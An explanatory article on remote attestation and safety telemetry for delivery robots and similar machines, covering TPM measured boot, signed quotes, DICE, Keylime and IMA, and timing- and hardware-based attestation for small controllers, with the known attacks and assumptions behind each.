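# Remote attestation and safety telemetry for deployed robots and AI systems: what they guarantee and where they fail

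## What attestation and telemetry are, and which attackers they face

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a machine proves the state of its software to a distant party. Telemetry is the data that a deployed machine records or transmits about its state, surroundings and actions. People rely on both when they cannot inspect a machine in person. In both cases, someone must decide how much to infer from a message that has arrived and passed its checks.

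A delivery robot, for example, might carry parcels from a depot to an apartment building, where an electronic door controller unlocks for approved robots. The robot's remote operator wants to know what software it is running, what it has done since it left the depot, and whether its report is accurate.

Attestation provides evidence of which software a robot started. As the robot starts, it computes a short fingerprint of each program before running it, and a protected chip later signs the result. Telemetry is data about what the robot does and what happens to it, such as its positions and speeds, its camera images, and the moment its lid opened. Small drones already send much of this data. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes radio links that carry telemetry and video to a ground station, and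 the broadcast of identity, position, velocity and altitude that US aviation rules require.

Neither attestation nor telemetry can establish that a report matches the world. According to Sharifi and colleagues, most small drones navigate by GPS alone, and civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a person with a transmitter can feed a receiver a false position. If the delivery robot navigates the same way, it can run the approved software, pass attestation, and still log a street it never visited. Combining the two techniques helps somewhat, because if attestation gives good reason to think that the approved logging program is running, the log probably contains what the sensors delivered. The sensor readings themselves may still be wrong, though researchers often assume they are accurate. For example, *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study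 of vehicles that request actions from roadside equipment, assumes that the physical system reports its own state faithfully.

### Hashes, signatures and nonces

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same string. Changing one byte of a robot's navigation program produces a completely different hash. A hash of the software taken before it runs is called a measurement. If the measurement matches the expected value, the program is the approved one, byte for byte, though it may still steer badly.

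A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The robot's chip signs a message with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The signature identifies the key, but someone has to provide separate evidence that the key exists only in this robot's chip.

A nonce is a fresh random number that the checking party sends with its request and expects to find inside the signed answer. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) describes an attack that works without one. An attacker requests an attestation from a healthy device, stores the answer, infects the device, and forwards the stored answer when the real request comes. With a nonce, the attack fails because the stored answer contains the wrong number. The review also presents nonces as the usual countermeasure against malware that answers from a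 saved copy of the approved code, but this seems to overstate the protection they give. Malware that can make the measuring routine hash the saved copy will get an answer with the right nonce in it. The nonce shows that the answer is recent, but the measuring routine must also be isolated from the malware to ensure that the answer describes the code that is actually running.

All of this assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the private key, an assumption that became less certain in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm, saw no immediate threat to the public, and said that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Three days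 earlier, the US National Security Agency had published an advisory urging a faster move to such standards. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the advisory's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. On this reading, the older RSA scheme might do as a stopgap, and the post-quantum signature scheme ML-DSA is fine. However, Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who advised after a briefing that people assume RSA is affected too.

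Anyone who could compute a robot's private key from its public key could produce valid attestation evidence on a laptop, without the robot. Robots with keys of an affected type would need keys of a different type, and robots whose chips support only the old schemes would need new chips.

### The roles, and one exchange between them

The common vocabulary for attestation comes from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as an informational document rather than a standard. It defines roles and messages but no wire protocol, and it notes that nobody can know how well a design meets the listed threats without a specific protocol to examine. When a vendor cites RFC 9334, a buyer therefore learns which terms the vendor uses but little about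 security.

| Term | Meaning | In the delivery example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The machine whose state is in question | The robot |
| Evidence | The claims that the attester sends about itself | Signed measurements of the robot's operating system and navigation program |
| Endorsement | A secure statement, usually from a manufacturer, about what the attester's hardware can do | A certificate for the key in the robot's chip |
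| Reference values | The values that approved software should produce | Hashes of the current software release |
| Verifier | The party that checks the evidence | A service that the building's owner has chosen |
| Relying party | The party that acts on the verifier's result | The door controller |

The operator can also be a relying party, for instance when deciding whether to leave the robot in service. Birkholz and colleagues list other uses, including hazardous equipment that accepts commands only from controllers in a known state, and a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model only to devices that pass attestation. Their definition of evidence also allows telemetry, so a robot may put its position into the same signed message as its software measurements. The signature protects the position against alteration in transit, but doesn't show that the position was correct when the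 robot signed it.

Inside the attester, the RFC separates a target environment, which is the software under examination, from an attesting environment, which collects the claims and signs them. In practice, the attesting environment can have more than one part. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that stores measurements and signs them with a key it does not release. It cannot inspect the software itself, so another component has to supply the measurements, and the attesting environment includes both the chip and that component.

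Suppose the robot reaches the building and requests entry. In the arrangement the RFC compares to an employer's background check, the exchange runs as follows.

1. The door controller asks the verifier for a nonce and relays it to the robot.
2. The robot's attesting environment gathers the measurements, adds the nonce, signs the whole and returns it to the door controller.
3. The door controller, which has no means of interpreting this evidence, forwards it to the verifier.
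4. The verifier checks that the signature belongs to a key that the manufacturer has endorsed, that the nonce is the one it issued, and that the measurements agree with the reference values.
5. The verifier signs an attestation result and sends it to the door controller.
6. The door controller applies its own policy to the result and unlocks the door, or leaves it shut.

Whether a robot is healthy and whether to admit it are separate decisions. An endorsement typically covers every device of a certain make, so a rival company's healthy robot of the same model will also pass verification. Birkholz and colleagues give the parallel case of an enterprise that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The door controller's policy must therefore also name the particular robots it will admit.

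The RFC also describes a passport arrangement, in which the robot gets a signed result from the verifier in advance and presents it at each door. The doors don't have to contact the verifier, but they rely on an older result.

To reject stale evidence, the verifier must account for both when the robot signed it and when the robot took the measurements. Suppose the verifier sends the nonce at time *t*₁ and appraises the evidence at time *t*₂. The robot must have signed in between, so the verifier can limit the signature's age by requiring *t*₂ − *t*₁ < *T*, for some threshold *T*. But the measurements may date from when the robot started up. If *a* is the time between measuring and signing, the verifier should require (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + *a* < *T*. With a threshold of ten seconds, a robot that took its measurements at startup at eight in the morning and answers a noon request within two seconds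 passes the first test but fails the second by almost four hours. The verifier can learn *a* only from the robot, and must trust the attesting environment to report it correctly. Even then, according to the RFC, the robot's state may change immediately after it sends the evidence.

So from a valid result, the door controller can conclude only that a key endorsed by the manufacturer signed a statement in the last few seconds that approved software was present when it was last measured. This does not establish that the robot is safe to admit. Even the limited conclusion holds only if certain components are intact, and which ones depends on the attacker.

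### From trusted PCs to a ladder of attackers

The idea of building such reports into ordinary computers goes back to October 1999, when Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance. The founding press release, forwarded to a cryptography mailing list as *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join* (Metzger, 1999), gives the motive as confidence in online business. It cites a forecast that internet trade between companies would grow from $43 billion in 1998 to $1.3 trillion in 2003. The alliance wanted hardware that could store secrets, sign data, check the machine's startup code and operating system, and report on their integrity. In April 2003 a successor, the Trusted Computing Group, took over the specifications. *Trusted Computing Group Forms* (Fisher, 2003) reported that the group planned to extend them to phones,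 handheld organisers and servers. The TPM became the group's most widely adopted product. Free-software advocates objected that the hardware would serve vendors against the machines' owners, and the dispute continues.

A robot that waits alone on a pavement faces more kinds of attackers than a desktop PC in an office. It helps to rank these attackers by how much of the robot each can reach.

The lowest attacker on the ladder is someone on the network. In the usual model, named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, this attacker can read, drop, delay, replay, alter or invent any message. Attestation is useful against them only if the robot and its key are intact, along with the verifier, the door controller and the public keys those two store. Even then, the attacker can block the evidence. Banks and colleagues note that most protocols treat a silent device as compromised, which they think is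 inadequate in a hospital or a nuclear reactor, where the device has to keep working. Telemetry is often more vulnerable, because many machines send it without comparable protection. Sharifi and colleagues describe attackers who intercept and modify drone telemetry in real time, and an experiment in which researchers injected commands through a Wi-Fi link whose encryption had long been broken.

The next attacker is a malicious program with ordinary privileges, such as a compromised add-on that displays advertisements on the robot's screen. The operating system and everything beneath it must be sound, because the operating system keeps the program away from the signing key and other programs' memory. The robot must also measure more than its startup code and operating system, or its report can be valid even when the malicious program is present. Telemetry also requires a logging program that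 rejects false entries from the malicious program.

An attacker who controls the operating system can rewrite the log before it is signed and feed the navigation program invented sensor readings. Attestation may survive this if the operating system cannot reach the measuring code, the signing key or the place where measurements accumulate, because they sit in a separate chip or in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated region of the processor. Much recent research makes these assumptions. *TrustMee* (2026), a design for checking evidence from rented cloud machines, assumes that the cloud provider may control the network, the host operating system and the layer that runs virtual machines, but that nobody can make the TEE sign a false measurement. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025), which concerns small connected devices, assumes a stronger attacker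 who controls everything outside a small trusted core, including sensors and motors. Under these conditions, a report about a robot's software can remain sound while its telemetry is worthless, because the readings pass through parts that the attacker controls.

Attackers may also have physical access to the machine. Banks and colleagues divide them into three types: those who get close enough to pick up secrets from side effects such as power use, those who capture the device and extract what it stores, and those who also change its hardware. They add that attestation protocols usually leave out all three, on the ground that a protocol cannot defend against them. The designs for small devices and for vehicles mentioned above both exclude physical attack. The chip itself must therefore resist these attackers for as long as they have it. The protections described in the RFC range from hardware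 that resists someone who opens the chip or disturbs its power supply to a Bluetooth speaker whose only real barrier may be a sturdy case. According to the RFC, a verifier may also reasonably trust a device on its owner's premises and distrust the same device in someone else's hands. Delivery robots spend their working day away from their owner's premises, and a thief, a customer or the robot's own operator could have physical control of one. Excluding physical attack was tolerable for office computers but is hard to defend for these robots.

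The most powerful attacker is the manufacturer or one of its suppliers, which need not break anything. The manufacturer typically installs the signing key, issues the endorsement and publishes the reference values. It could therefore endorse a key it has kept a copy of, or list the hash of a release with a hidden back door as approved, and the verifier would find nothing wrong. An intruder in the factory's computer system could do the same without the manufacturer's knowledge. Birkholz and colleagues observe that some factories protect keys inside secure silicon while others depend on locked doors and limited access, and that encrypting a key in transit only raises the question of who protected the encryption key. Generating the private key inside the chip lessens the problem, but someone must still verify that the endorsed public key came from that chip. The checks in the exchange at the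 door cannot protect against a dishonest manufacturer, since each uses something the manufacturer supplied. The report could be trusted only if an honest party independent of the manufacturer had examined the hardware and the approved software.

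## Measured boot and signed quotes

The delivery robot begins recording the evidence it presents at the apartment door when someone switches it on. Its computer starts in stages. Firmware on the circuit board sets up the hardware and loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel then starts the applications, including the controller program that drives the robot. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM before handing over control. A malicious kernel that ran before it was hashed could substitute a clean copy for hashing. Hashing first prevents this, because the TPM already holds the malicious kernel's hash when that kernel starts running.

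No earlier code can check the program that takes the first measurement. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), a guide to attesting routers and similar equipment, calls this program the root of trust for measurement. Everyone who relies on the chain has to assume that the program works correctly, and the guide adds that neither the TPM nor its supplier can guarantee this. A manufacturer can protect the program by storing it in read-only memory or by accepting only signed updates to it. Some hardware has no such program. *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (2024), a study of attestation on small computers outside data centres, gives the Raspberry Pi as an example and mentions a prototype that tried to work around the gap. If a robot is built on such a board with an added TPM, its reports could be correctly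 signed even though there is no particular reason to trust the first measurement in them.

### How the register accumulates measurements

A TPM has between eight and twenty-four Platform Configuration Registers, each large enough for one hash. Software cannot write a value of its choice into them. It can only ask the chip to "extend" a register, which means hashing the old value together with the new measurement and storing the result:

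new value = H(old value, measurement)

If the register starts at zero, and *F*, *K* and *C* are the measurements of the robot's firmware, kernel and controller, the final value is H(H(H(0, *F*), *K*), *C*). Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a simplified H(old, *m*), the last three digits of 7 × old + *m*, with *F* = 412, *K* = 305 and *C* = 268.

| | Approved start-up | Altered kernel | Kernel and controller in reverse order |
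|---|---|---|---|
| Register at reset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first stage | firmware 412 → 412 | firmware 412 → 412 | firmware 412 → 412 |
| After the second stage | kernel 305 → 189 | kernel 306 → 190 | controller 268 → 152 |
| After the third stage | controller 268 → 591 | controller 268 → 598 | kernel 305 → 369 |

Changing a stage or the order of the stages alters every later value, because the formula multiplies the old value by seven before adding the new one.

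The toy function lets an attacker cancel an earlier measurement, which a real hash must prevent. An attacker who runs the altered kernel, and so has 190 in the register, can add a measurement of 261 instead of 268 to return the register to 591. Nobody knows a feasible way to find such a compensating value for SHA-256, the hash function in current TPMs. The malicious kernel can therefore add measurements but cannot cancel the one the firmware took of it.

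The example uses a single register for simplicity. By convention, the early firmware goes into register 0, the program that loads the operating system into register 4, and files that a running Linux system measures into register 10. Odd-numbered registers usually hold the settings for the code in the preceding register. According to Fedorkow and colleagues, the only reason to have several registers is to let a supplier update one class of software without changing the values for the others.

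### The quote and the replay of the log

When the verifier sends its nonce, the TPM reads the registers, combines their values with the nonce and signs the result inside the chip, producing a signed statement called a quote. The chip signs quotes with an attestation key, which it uses for nothing else. The robot also needs an ordinary identity key that will sign any challenge from a remote party. If one key did both jobs, malware controlling the operating system could write a false quote full of approved values and have the chip sign it as a challenge. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore ask for separate keys, with certificates that carry the same serial number so that the verifier can link them.

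The verifier also needs a record of the measurements that produced the final value, so the robot keeps an event log that lists each measurement and what it describes. The log is unsigned and stored in ordinary memory, so malware can edit it. To detect edits, the verifier replays the log by starting a simulated register at zero, extending it with each logged hash in order, and comparing the result with the value in the quote. Suppose the altered kernel from the example changes its own entry from 306 to 305. The replay gives 591, but the signed quote contains 598, so the verifier rejects the evidence.

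If the replay succeeds, the verifier compares the log entries with its reference values. It can skip the log when the register holds a known good value, which is practical for the earliest stages because they run once and in a fixed order. An operating system starts many programs at once, in an order that varies between start-ups, so the register may have no single correct final value.

A successful replay proves that the chip received those hashes in that order, but not that the hashes describe what ran. Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the security guide of an open-source attestation system, explains that the TPM does not authenticate the software that sends it measurements, so any program on the machine can append entries. The hashes are reliable evidence of what ran only if the firmware and the kernel accurately report what they load.

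### Recording and refusing

Many machines also use secure boot, which checks signatures during start-up. According to *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026), secure boot halts the machine when a check fails, while measured boot stores a hash and continues. With secure boot, a delivery robot that has an unsigned kernel never leaves the depot. With measured boot alone, it still drives to the apartment building, where the door stays locked if somebody checks the robot's quote. Without that check, measured boot has no effect on what the robot can do.

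Measured boot can enforce something locally if the TPM "seals" a key, which means that it releases the key only while chosen registers hold chosen values. Windows and Linux computers use this to unlock encrypted disks. An operator could seal the key that decrypts a robot's customer addresses, so that the addresses stay unreadable if the robot starts up with altered software.

Secure boot accepts any software with a valid signature, including an old bootloader with a known flaw. According to Keylime's guide, attackers have succeeded this way, and vendors find it hard to revoke the signing keys because many machines would then fail to start. The guide recommends that the verifier also check the bootloader's hash in the log against a list of current versions. The operator can then reject an outdated bootloader remotely without preventing the machines that still use it from starting.

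### Measuring programs after start-up

The boot chain ends with the kernel, but the robot's controller is a file that the kernel opens afterwards. Linux measures such files with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which researchers proposed in 2004. When a program runs or opens a file that IMA's policy covers, the kernel hashes the file, adds an entry to IMA's log and extends register 10. Many later projects build on IMA, for example to cover containers or text files, but *PDRIMA* (2025) observes that they all still depend on an intact kernel.

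Keylime automates the checking. An agent on the monitored machine collects the IMA log and requests quotes from the TPM, and a verifier elsewhere appraises them at regular intervals. A registrar keeps track of the keys. The agent cannot forge a quote, so the verifier does not have to trust it. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), researchers ran a script that was missing from a server's list of approved files, and Keylime detected it in under a second. It could then isolate the server by revoking its network and disk keys. The researchers also compiled the Linux kernel while IMA measured every program executed and every file the administrator account read, and found no noticeable slowdown. A robot on a mobile connection would presumably take longer to report than a server in a data centre.

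This process, called continuous attestation, consists of repeated signatures over a growing log. Keylime does not hash running programs again at each check, and according to its guide, the IMA log cannot establish a file's current state. In February 2025 Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, described two further gaps to the Linux kernel's developers. IMA normally logs an unchanged file only once between restarts, so the log is not a full history of what ran. When an interpreter such as Python is given a script to run, IMA may record the interpreter but omit the script. Measuring every file that programs read would catch the script, but Wang suspected that it would slow the system unbearably. The second gap matters to any operator whose robot software includes Python scripts.

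### DICE, for devices without a TPM

Some parts of a robot are too small or cheap for a TPM. For example, the board that drives a wheel motor may have only a single microcontroller. The Trusted Computing Group designed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) for such devices. It requires a secret unique to the chip and a small amount of hardware that hides the secret after use. DICE uses measurements to derive keys, whereas a TPM accumulates them in a register.

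Suppose the motor board runs a small loader *L*, which starts the motor program *M*.

1. At reset, the hardware computes *s* = KDF(*U*, H(*L*)), where *U* is the chip's secret and KDF is a one-way function for deriving keys. It then blocks all access to *U* until the next reset.
2. The loader derives an identity key pair from *s*. The manufacturer certified the public key of this pair at the factory.
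3. The loader hashes the motor program and derives a second key pair from *s* and H(*M*). It signs a certificate that contains the new public key and H(*M*), erases *s* and the private identity key, and starts the motor program with the second pair.
4. The motor program signs the verifier's nonce with its own key. The verifier follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and compares H(*M*) with the reference value.

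If an attacker alters the loader, *s* changes, and the board ends up with an identity key that the manufacturer never certified. If the attacker alters the motor program, the intact loader puts a hash into the certificate that doesn't match the approved program's. The altered program also cannot compute the approved program's key, because that requires *s*.

The guarantee holds only if the hardware keeps *U* secret and the loader measures correctly and erases its secrets. A flaw that leaks *s* would let an attacker certify any hash. Repairing the loader changes the board's identity key, so the manufacturer must certify the new key. Updating the motor program requires only a new reference value.

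### What a valid quote implies

After accepting the robot's quote and logs, the verifier needs seven premises to infer from the quote what software the robot has.

1. The key that signed the quote exists only in this robot's TPM, and the TPM uses it only to sign true copies of its registers.
2. The nonce in the quote is one that the verifier has just issued and that nobody could have predicted.
3. The registers return to zero only when the robot restarts, and the first code to run after a restart measures its successor correctly.
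4. Every approved stage, for as long as it runs, measures whatever the policy covers before loading it.
5. Nobody can find different software with the same hash.
6. The logs, when replayed, produce the values in the quote, and every hash in them matches a reference value.
7. The reference values belong to the software that the operator meant to approve.

Therefore, everything the measurement policy covers that the robot loaded between its last restart and the TPM's signing of the quote was approved software, byte for byte.

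The hash of the first measured stage is correct (premise 3) and matches a reference value, so that stage is approved software. It therefore measured the next stage correctly (premise 4), and the same reasoning applies to each stage up to the controller. The first unapproved stage, if malicious, can falsify every later measurement, but the stage before it has already recorded its hash correctly, so that hash always appears in the log.

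The verifier can fully check only premise 6 of the seven. It can also confirm that the signature fits a certified key and that the nonce is the one it sent, which supports premises 1 and 2 without establishing them. Premise 1 includes the physical claim that the chip is in this robot. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if someone moves a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device, the verifier may be unable to tell the difference. Premise 2 failed in Keylime, whose developers found in 2026 that one of its modes had used a fixed nonce. This allowed an intruder to replay old quotes, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-6420*. OSV's *GHSA-q8w6-w55c-ccv5* (2026) lists two affected releases and a corrected one. Premise 5 is doubtful for older TPMs, which support only the hash function SHA-1, because researchers have found different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash.

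Premise 4 is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the kernel runs IMA and so has to stay intact for as long as the robot is on. The firmware has to behave as written for only a few seconds, although flaws in measuring firmware do occur. An attacker who takes over the kernel at noon can load further programs without measuring them, and a quote at one o'clock will still pass. Some designs assume this cannot happen. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for attesting applications that use a TEE, explicitly assumes that no attacker can modify the kernel after start-up.

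### What a valid quote leaves open

Even if all seven premises hold, the approved software may still steer badly. Fedorkow and colleagues leave the device's owner to decide whether a package is the right one for the job. Once somebody discovers a flaw, attestation lets the operator look up which robots have loaded the affected version.

The robot's settings and data may also be wrong, because the conclusion covers only what the policy measures. The policy in the 2019 server experiment covered executed programs and files that the administrator account read. Under that policy, a robot's controller running under an ordinary account could read an altered map or a higher speed limit without either file appearing in the log. Neural network weights are also data, and operators have to decide whether to measure them. The verifier cannot discover such omissions from the evidence. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and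 Švenda, 2026) presents a tool that records every message between a virtual machine and its TPM, but it cannot detect a component that nobody measured, because there is no message to record.

The conclusion also doesn't cover a program's memory after loading. If an attacker exploits a bug in the running controller and changes its instructions in memory, the file on disk keeps its hash and the next quote looks the same. *Evolution of Remote Attestation* (Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, 2026), a review of 110 publications, separates static evidence, such as file hashes, from dynamic evidence, such as memory contents or the path a program takes through its code. Quotes over boot and IMA logs are static evidence. Software can also change after one check and change back before the next. Researchers have tried to close this gap on small controllers.

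Finally, the robot may have the right code, the right settings and intact memory and still behave dangerously. Its brakes may have worn out, or mud may cover a camera, and the quote will be the same as it would be without the fault.

### Keeping reference values current

Premise 7 creates the most routine work, because every legitimate update changes some hashes. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) explains that a verifier that compares hashes with a list cannot distinguish an update from tampering. A robot that updates itself overnight could therefore be refused access everywhere the next morning. Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating-system updates caused Keylime to reject healthy machines. Frequent false alarms are also a security problem, because an operator who sees one after every update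 will be tempted to ignore them.

The number of acceptable states also grows quickly. If ten components feed one register in a fixed order, and each may be in its old or new version during a gradual rollout, the register has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 acceptable final values. A verifier that replays the log and checks each entry separately needs only twenty hashes, but it needs the complete log and will also accept untested combinations of versions.

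An update can even change where the measurements go. Lacko and Švenda studied versions of systemd, the software that starts services on most major Linux distributions, released between 2020 and 2025. They started their main test system 1,000 times with each version and compared the messages sent to the TPM with the event log and the documentation. The event log matched the messages for the ordinary boot stages. But systemd's boot program began measuring the kernel's start-up parameters in 2016, and the documentation didn't mention this until 2021. In 2022 the measurement moved from register 8 to register 12. Some newer measurements appear only in separate files, as IMA's do, so a verifier that requests just the main log cannot account for the values in the registers. Lacko and Švenda found no usage pattern common to the systems they examined and concluded that each needs its own analysis.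 The operator of a mixed fleet therefore has to repeat part of that analysis for each new version of the operating system.

Liam Wisehart (2026) recommends attestation for server fleets but calls measuring every boot step on every machine "a tremendous undertaking". Software suppliers can do some of this work. Fedorkow and colleagues expect them to publish signed lists of reference values, which can ship with the software. Keylime includes a tool that builds lists of file hashes from Linux distributions' package repositories. The 2021 study of updates shipped digital signatures for the changed files, so that a verifier could recognise a legitimate file without having seen its hash before.

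Approving a signer spares the operator from listing every hash, but it has the same weakness as secure boot, because an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. Approving individual hashes excludes old versions but requires a list that is always accurate. An operator could combine the two by accepting a supplier's signature and keeping a shorter list of versions that the verifier must reject, though someone must keep that list current too.

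*TrustMee* addresses a related problem, maintaining the verifier's code. Each type of TEE produces evidence in its own format, so Trustee, the open-source verifier that TrustMee extends, has eleven modules to read these formats. A bug in one module can compromise checks for every platform. With TrustMee, the evidence instead specifies a small program that can check it, and the verifier runs this program in a sandbox, which limits what the program can access.

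An attester that chooses its own checking program could choose one that approves everything. To prevent this, the verifier hashes the program and reports the hash in the attestation result, along with the signer's key if there is one. The operator's policy accepts only programs with an approved hash or signer, and the verifier must select that policy without relying on the program's output. If the policy approves a TEE vendor as signer, the vendor can publish a corrected program without changing the verifiers. TrustMee limits the use of old signed versions by giving signatures an expiry date, and verifiers can also check whether the vendor has revoked a program. TrustMee cannot detect mistakes in an approved checking program.

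None of this supplies the hash of the robot's next controller release, but one of TrustMee's test cases suggests a way to reduce the number of hashes operators must maintain. In that case, a file controls which software a host may start inside a protected virtual machine. The file contains fixed rules and a part that varies between deployments. The checking program hashes the rules and compares the hash with an approved list, but it extracts the variable part as ordinary values, such as the names of permitted software images. Operators can change these values without registering a new hash, and the final policy can still reject any of them. A robot could report its speed limit in the same way, as a number that the door controller compares with the building's maximum.

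## Proofs for small controllers

Many of the microcontrollers in a delivery robot have neither a TPM nor the hidden secret that DICE requires. The boards that drive the wheels, read the bumper switch and work the lid latch may have only a few kilobytes of memory and one slow processor, and may let any program read any address. Malware on such a board can read every key and imitate every measuring routine. Researchers first tried to attest such boards without adding hardware, by timing their responses.

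### Attestation by timing alone

Even when the verifier sends a nonce, malware can measure a saved copy of the approved program. SWATT, which Arvind Seshadri and colleagues published in 2004, makes this slower. The board uses the nonce to generate a pseudo-random sequence of addresses, reads the byte at each address and mixes it into a checksum. The verifier does the same calculation on its own copy of the program and times the board's answer. Malware takes longer to answer because before every read it has to check whether the address falls in the part it has altered, and if so read the clean copy instead.

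Suppose an honest read takes 20 processor cycles and the malware's extra check takes 3. At 8 MHz, a million reads take 2.5 seconds on a clean board and 2.875 seconds on an infected one, so a verifier that rejects answers after 2.7 seconds catches the malware. This works only if nobody can write a faster checksum. If an attacker can do the honest part in 17 cycles, the infected board also finishes in 2.5 seconds, so the designers have to make the checksum as fast as they can. Pioneer, which the same group published in 2005, applied the idea to PCs. Its checksum also covers the measuring code, which then hashes a chosen program and starts it.

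The time limit also works only if the connection's delay is predictable and the board gets no outside help. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, consider timing unsuitable for connections with variable delays and for devices that can get help from a more powerful computer. In the example, a mobile connection whose delay varies by half a second would hide the malware's 0.375-second delay, and a laptop could compute the checksum for the robot and answer early.

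Even with a perfect connection, malware can avoid the delay. *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated this on commodity wireless sensors. In one attack, the malware restores the approved program before the checksum starts and moves to memory that the checksum does not cover, so the checksum runs at full speed over a clean program. The malware leaves behind false return addresses, which are stored values that determine where the processor continues when a routine ends. After the checksum, these addresses send the processor through fragments of the approved program that together reinstall the malware, a technique called return-oriented programming.

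Other schemes filled spare memory with random data so that malware would have nowhere to keep a clean copy of the approved program. Castelluccia and colleagues got around this by compressing the program to make room and unpacking it when the checksum needed it. They also devised attacks on SWATT and a related family of schemes. Two of SWATT's designers, Adrian Perrig and Leendert van Doorn, disputed some of these findings. Whoever is right, a prompt and correct answer does not show that the board was clean just before the checksum or will be clean just after it.

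Timing-based attestation still appeals to owners of existing devices because they cannot change the hardware. In a doctoral dissertation, Surminski presents RealSWATT as the first software-based attestation scheme for embedded systems with real-time constraints. It reserves a processor core for attestation so that control tasks on another core can meet their deadlines. SWATT was meant to work on the simplest hardware, but a single-core motor board has no core to spare for RealSWATT.

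### A small rule in hardware

Aurélien Francillon and Daniele Perito, who took part in the attacks on SWATT, later helped design SMART (El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues, 2012), an alternative that needs a little extra hardware. SMART keeps the measuring routine and a secret key in read-only memory, and an added circuit lets the processor read the key only while executing that routine. The routine computes a message authentication code, a short tag that depends on the key, the nonce and every byte of the attested memory. Malware can start the routine, but the tag is then computed over memory that includes the malware.

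Message authentication codes take much less computation than signatures, but the verifier has to hold the same secret key as the board. Anyone who steals the verifier's copy can forge the board's reports. A verifier that checks TPM quotes doesn't have this weakness because it holds only a public key.

SMART's implementation of the rule contained a subtle mistake. An interrupt makes a processor suspend one routine and run another. SMART's routine switches interrupts off before it uses the key, and its designers assumed that the change takes effect instantly. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues found a short delay while trying to prove that designs of this kind are secure. An attacker could compromise the key during that delay.

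Their own design, VRASED, adds a hardware module that monitors seven signals from the processor, such as the address of the current instruction and the address of any memory access. If the signals break one of ten rules, the module resets the chip before the next instruction. In the notation of temporal logic, where **G** means "at all times", the rule that protects the key is

**G** { (PC ∉ CR) ∧ R ∧ (D ∈ KR) → reset }

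Here PC is the address of the current instruction, CR is the memory that holds the measuring routine, R is the read signal, D is the address the processor is reading, and KR is the memory that holds the key. Any attempt to read the key from outside the routine therefore resets the chip. Other rules force the processor to enter the routine at its first instruction and leave at its last, forbid interrupts in between, and reserve working memory for the routine alone. Three rules restrict direct memory access, in which a separate circuit copies data without the processor.

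A model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach, confirmed that the module obeys all ten rules. The check took 0.28 seconds on a desktop computer because the module is tiny and the processor around it was not included. The code that computes the tag comes from a library with its own machine-checked proof. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues combined these results to prove two properties of the whole design.

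- **Soundness.** Let *M* be the content of the attested memory when the routine starts, *c* the nonce and *K* the key. If no reset occurs, the routine ends with the tag HMAC(KDF(*K*, *c*), *M*), where KDF derives a one-time key and HMAC is a standard authentication code. Malware cannot dodge the measurement by moving from one block of memory to another while the routine runs.
- **Security.** The attacker controls all other software and can run the routine as often as they like. They then receive a random nonce and win if they produce a valid tag for content that the memory did not hold. With realistic computing power, their chance of winning is negligible unless they can forge HMAC itself.

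The proofs depend on seven assumptions. Five describe the processor: its instruction address is always accurate, memory accesses and direct memory accesses each raise the right signals, a reset clears the registers, and every interrupt raises its signal. The other two are that the compiler clears the registers when a routine returns and preserves the meaning of the verified code. No verified compiler existed for this processor, so the team trusted an ordinary one. They also translated the library's guarantee into temporal logic by hand. The proofs exclude physical attacks, such as making the chip skip an instruction or extracting the key from its memory.

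If the assumptions hold, a verifier that receives a valid tag knows that the attested memory held exactly *M* when the routine last started, and that this start came after the verifier chose the nonce. For a motor board, this is in one respect a stronger guarantee than a TPM quote gives, because the routine rereads the memory at each check, while a TPM quote repeats measurements made at start-up.

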